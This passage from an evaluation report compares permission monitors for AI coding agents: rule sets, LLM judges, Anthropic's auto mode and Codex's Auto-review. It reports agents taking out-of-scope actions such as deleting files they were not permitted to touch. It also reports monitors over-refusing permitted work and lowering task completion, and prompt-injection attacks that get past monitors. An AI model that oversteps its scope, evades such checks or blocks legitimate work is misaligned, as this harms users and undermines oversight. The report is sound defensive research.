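| Qwen3-Coder with a list of threats | 67.3% | 11.2% | 73.09% | 46 ms |
| Qwen3-Coder with a general safety instruction | 63.2% | 17.0% | 66.99% | 48 ms |
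| NeMo Guardrails, using Qwen3-Coder | 58.2% | 7.6% | 68.63% | 95 ms |
| Granite Guardian | 82.3% | 45.9% | 65.58% | 17 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% | 1.2% | 55.95% | 50 ms |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 30.0% | 1.8% | 45.21% | 460 ms |

The simpler rule systems rarely blocked a harmless command, but the best of them missed more than 40% of dangerous ones. CARE's rules did better than every model. Granite Guardian caught the largest share of dangerous commands, but it also blocked nearly half the harmless ones. IBM's Granite Guardian, Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard were built to judge unsafe text, not shell commands, so their poor results are not very surprising.

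The test favoured rules in several ways. Every check judged the command without the user's request or the conversation, which removes the main advantage of a learned monitor. Qwen3-Coder also had to answer in at most eight tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so it couldn't reason first as auto mode's second stage does. Liu and colleagues tuned CARE on 1,313 other commands from the same pool. They kept close variants of those commands out of the test, but 92 of CARE's rules come from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, and 137 of the dangerous commands simulate techniques from that catalogue. They acknowledge some overlap is possible.

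The rules and the model also made different mistakes. CARE's rules were right and Qwen3-Coder was wrong on 70 commands, while the reverse was true of 20. The rules caught 92% of the commands that targeted passwords and keys, against 66% for the model. But the model caught 23 of the 24 commands that would keep an attacker's program running after a restart, while the rules caught 18.

F1 also depends on the share of commands that are dangerous. In this test it was 40%, far more than in ordinary work. If it were only 1% and every check kept the same error rates, OpenClaw4Layer would score about 61%, CARE with its model 57%, CARE's rules alone 43%, and Qwen3-Coder with its list of threats about 11%. OpenClaw4Layer would move into first place because false alarms lower F1 more when nearly every command is harmless. Its lead would be uncertain because it depends on OpenClaw4Layer blocking one harmless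 command while CARE blocked three.

### Unfamiliar commands and everyday tasks

CARE lost its lead on three further sets of dangerous commands, each paired with an equal number of harmless ones, and a different check came first on each set.

| Dangerous commands | Best check | Its F1 | F1 of CARE's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 uses of misusable programs | Qwen3-Coder with a list of threats | 83.56% | 67.77% |
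| 250 disguised commands | Llama Guard 3 | 91.70% | 87.92% |
| 123 snippets from published exploits | 22 text patterns | 81.52% | 67.98% |

The last row is surprising because the same 22 patterns caught only 17% of the dangerous commands in the main test. Liu and colleagues explain that published exploits often contain stock destructive commands, which a keyword list catches easily. Llama Guard's results are just as uneven, since it missed most of the dangerous commands in the main test.

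CARE's rules blocked between 9% and 16% of the harmless commands in these sets, compared with 1.8% in the main test. Unfamiliarity may explain only part of the difference, because Liu and colleagues deliberately included harmless commands that look dangerous. But a team that adopted CARE because of the 1.8% figure could get many more false alarms than it expected.

False alarms also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In another experiment, an agent had up to five turns to solve each of 300 harmless shell tasks. It solved 65.3% with no check and the same share with CARE and its model, which blocked four commands in total. When Qwen3-Coder judged every command, it refused 176 times and the agent solved 57.7%. Granite Guardian refused 529 times, and the agent solved 49.3%.

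In Liu and colleagues' main test of CARE, Qwen3-Coder missed more dangerous actions than CARE's rules did. Yang found the opposite in tests of AgentTrust. DeepSeek-V3, judging alone, missed 2.3% of the dangerous actions in one benchmark and 1.7% in the other, less than half the miss rate of AgentTrust's rules. However, it raised more false alarms than the rules, at 7.5% and 3.2%. The two studies used different models, rules and actions, and neither shows whether rules or models are better in general.

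### People and auto mode on the same planted commands

Early in 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. Careful reviewers would also approve nearly every request if nearly all were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users can be more critical of other requests, and they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

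To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode.

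| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check, since they stopped only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. They stopped about 15% of those that auto mode blocked, so the commands that got past the monitor seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

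Early in a session, testers stopped about 17% of the planted commands. After 50 or more prompts they stopped about 5%, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is good evidence of reviewer fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the problem, since even fresh testers approved about five in six planted commands. Trębacz and colleagues add that people may lack the expertise to understand a command's consequences, which reducing the number of prompts wouldn't fix.

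Asking a person is also worthwhile in fewer cases when they often miss the danger. In the earlier example, a one-minute prompt saved 4.8 minutes on average if the person always noticed the danger. If they notice it 17% of the time, the prompt saves about 0.8 minutes, which is less than the minute it takes.

The testers' result probably understates how well developers protect their own work. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and they may have assumed that commands in a test environment couldn't do real harm. Someone who reads a command that would delete their company's database has a much stronger reason to stop. The study also provides no evidence about developers who deliberately check each command on a sensitive system, for whom Anthropic still recommends manual review.

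Auto mode's 89% also calls for caution. A command swapped into a session at random may have nothing to do with the task, which makes it easier for a monitor to recognise than an overeager action that looks like the next sensible step. The result also doesn't measure false alarms, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Even so, a gap of 800 commands to 6 is far too large to be chance.

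For many users, auto mode does not replace careful review. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks altogether, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One scale measured the severity of any harm, with 7 for damage such as deleting rows from a production database. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

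Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher in manual sessions at every severity level Anthropic checked.

This is closer to ordinary use than the tester study, but the developers chose their own mode, and those who approve actions by hand may do so because they work on riskier systems. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, and the unflagged sessions contained no serious harm. Serious harm would then appear in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, making auto mode slightly worse. Without the real flagging rates, the comparison can't show which mode leads to less harm overall.

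### Attacks that Anthropic commissioned

Auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% in Apollo Research's retest, which was part of a two-week pilot with Anthropic. The attacks covered data leaks, safety-related threats and a broad range of other failures. Both percentages include the attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic, so some of the improvement comes from cases Anthropic had used to strengthen the monitor. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic.

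Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in the versions of Claude Code and Codex available in July 2026. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, withheld them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times per configuration. An attack counted as successful if it led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking private data.

| Agent and mode | Successful attacks |
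|---|---|
| Claude models in auto mode | 0 of 720 for each of three models |
| Claude models with permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The zero success rate with auto mode is limited evidence that its defences work, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, only about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded with the checks off. Codex's results are better evidence about its protections, since the success rate was about 70% lower with Auto-review than with full access.

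Ten attempts at one scenario aren't ten independent tests. If the 72 scenarios count as the sample, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. The tests also used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, without the safeguards in the companies' own browser tools.

Willison responded to the result by asking for more independent confirmation. Later the same month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that worked against Opus 5 in auto mode. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the attack succeeded in three of five runs, and that a variant succeeded in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another. Rehberger warned that these samples are too small to give a general success rate. The attack wasn't among the 72 scenarios, so both results can be true.

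### Independent tests with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* reports the first independent evaluation of Claude Code's auto mode. The evaluation used 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files, in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted targets or the level of risk were not. Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared each one with a reference answer.

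Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the reference answer (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). More than a third of all actions were edits inside the project, which the monitor doesn't review, and an agent can sometimes edit a file to get the same result as a shell command. In the file-deletion tasks, where agents often did this, the miss rate was 92.9%. But the monitor also missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions it did review, and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

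In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the same 128 tasks. The lead author isn't the Yang who built AgentTrust. They set Codex to require approval for commands that changed anything, even inside the sandbox, so its reviewer judged more actions than it normally would.

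| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three monitors blocked out-of-scope actions at a significantly higher rate than permitted ones. Taken alone, this suggests the monitors were close to useless on these tasks.

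The labels mostly explain this result. One user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the reference answer, the agent could delete only that user's own files, but the request didn't say so. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. The monitor therefore couldn't have checked the action against the rule, though it could have blocked the action because the request was unclear.

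Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which targets were permitted, and had the products judge the same actions again.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which a stricter threshold could not have achieved. When the agents repeated the tasks from the start with the clearer requests, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Telling the agent exactly what it may touch worked better than relying on a monitor to work it out afterwards. But the added sentences came from the reference answers, so they were complete and correct. Real users would leave things out, and Yang and colleagues didn't test partial or mistaken instructions.

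Using a stronger model as the monitor didn't solve the problem. When Claude Opus 5.5 replaced Claude Code's usual monitor, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24. This happened only because Opus refused to answer every request in the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134. In the other two products, stronger models missed slightly more actions than the usual models did.

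Adding tool results helped once the rules were clear. Yang and colleagues built a common version of the check and ran it with several models. With clear rules but no tool results, the check missed 60% of the out-of-scope job cancellations, because the command gave only a job number, not the job's owner. With tool results, it missed 4%. This supports OpenAI's decision to show tool results to its reviewer, at least when nobody has planted an attack in them.

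Codex's remaining errors came instead from approving unauthorised actions it had already detected. In one run with clear requests, its reviewer identified 30 medium-risk actions that the user hadn't properly authorised, but approved 16 of them, usually because the damage would be small or reversible. The benchmark counts each of these approvals as a miss, though OpenAI may consider them acceptable.

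### Calls that an agent could have made

Most tests judge only the actions that an agent proposes. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) also tested calls that the agent could have made. They took 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, and generated thousands of tool calls that the tasks didn't need. In one task, a user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The agent doesn't need to check the account balance or pay a stranger to do this.

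Each unneeded call has a weight of 1, 3, 9 or 27, depending on whether someone could undo it and whether it affects other people or money. The score is a weighted share:

```
leakage = weight of unneeded calls allowed / weight of all unneeded calls
```

Suppose a test consists of the balance check, with a weight of 1, and the payment, with a weight of 27. A defence that allows only the balance check scores 1/28, or about 0.04, while one that allows only the payment scores 27/28, or about 0.96.

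Auto mode had a leakage of 0.30, while four research defences had between 0.08 and 0.13. An allowlist of the tool names each task needed had 0.36, so auto mode was only a little tighter than a rule that ignores arguments. But auto mode interfered much less with legitimate work than most of the research defences. It refused at most 8 of 316 permitted calls and reduced task completion by 3.4 percentage points, while one research defence reduced completion by 35 to 46 points. Another, Progent, had a leakage of 0.10 and no measurable effect on completion in its better configuration, which suggests that auto mode could be tighter without disrupting more work.

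The score is harsh on auto mode, which is designed to block harmful or unauthorised actions, not all unnecessary ones. Allowing a needless balance check counts against it, although few users would mind. Sharma and colleagues also gave auto mode each call without the calls that would normally come before it. The benchmark's own grading could confirm only 27% of their labels, so the rest depend on their construction rules.

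One study didn't report an attack success rate because the benchmark's standard attack no longer worked on its agent, even without a defence. Yang and colleagues ran 244 injection cases, and none of them produced out-of-scope actions either. As models learn to ignore published injections, such tests become less useful for evaluating monitors.

### One product with miss rates from 0% to 81%

The published results for auto mode cover almost the whole range from excellent to very poor.

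| Test | What counted as dangerous | Missed or successful |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs' injections | An attack that caused a harmful action | 0% |
| Anthropic's synthetic data leaks | Generated attempts to send out private data | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's retest | Synthetic attacks in real coding sessions | 7% |
| Anthropic's tester study | Clearly dangerous commands planted in prompts | 11% |
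| Anthropic's overeager actions | Actions that employees refused or someone flagged later | 17% |
| Yang and colleagues | Actions outside a reference answer | 54% |
| *Measuring the Permission Gate* | Actions outside a reference answer | 81% |

Anthropic changed the monitor between some of these tests, but most of the variation probably comes from differences between the actions tested. Auto mode did better when the danger was more obvious, and did worst when the danger depended on something the user hadn't said. *Measuring the Permission Gate* attributes its high miss rate to a different workload and doesn't present it as contradicting Anthropic's 17%.

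Ranking auto mode against CARE or Auto-review by these percentages would be meaningless for the same reason. CARE missed 24% of the dangerous commands in its main test, but it had never been given a user's request, and most of those commands were attacks. Auto mode's 17% was measured on well-meant actions that nobody could judge without the request.

Studies also count errors differently. In Liu and colleagues' test, NeMo Guardrails blocked 7.6% of the harmless commands, while Yang reported a false-positive rate of 96.2% for the same system. The two tests used different models and instructions. Yang also counts a warning about a harmless action as a false positive, even though AgentTrust lets an action run when it only issues a warning.

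Even a label based on real behaviour can mislead. Trębacz and colleagues found that Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. If those users were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, some of the requests may have been dangerous, and Auto-review's approval of them would still have been counted as correct.

Two studies of Anthropic's auto mode may test different systems. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a comparison of approval systems that ran auto mode with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the monitor. That setup tests Anthropic's rules and instructions, but not the monitor that Anthropic's customers use.

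Small samples add further uncertainty. The wide confidence interval around Anthropic's 17% comes from the Wilson method, a standard calculation for proportions. It uses the observed rate p, the sample size n and a constant z, which is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

```
interval = [ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

p = 9/52, n = 52:   (0.210 ± 0.109) / 1.074  =  9% to 30%
```

So the true miss rate on actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from half to nearly twice the published figure. The same calculation for Claude Code's 13 misses in 24 actions gives 35% to 72%. The two ranges don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 17% and 54%. But the second range is very wide, and calculating it this way assumes the 24 actions are independent, although some may come from similar tasks.

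Repeating a test can also change the result. When Yang and colleagues gave those 24 actions to Claude Code's monitor three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. They recommend that anyone reporting a miss rate also describe how the actions were labelled, what information the requests contained about permitted targets, and what the monitor could read.
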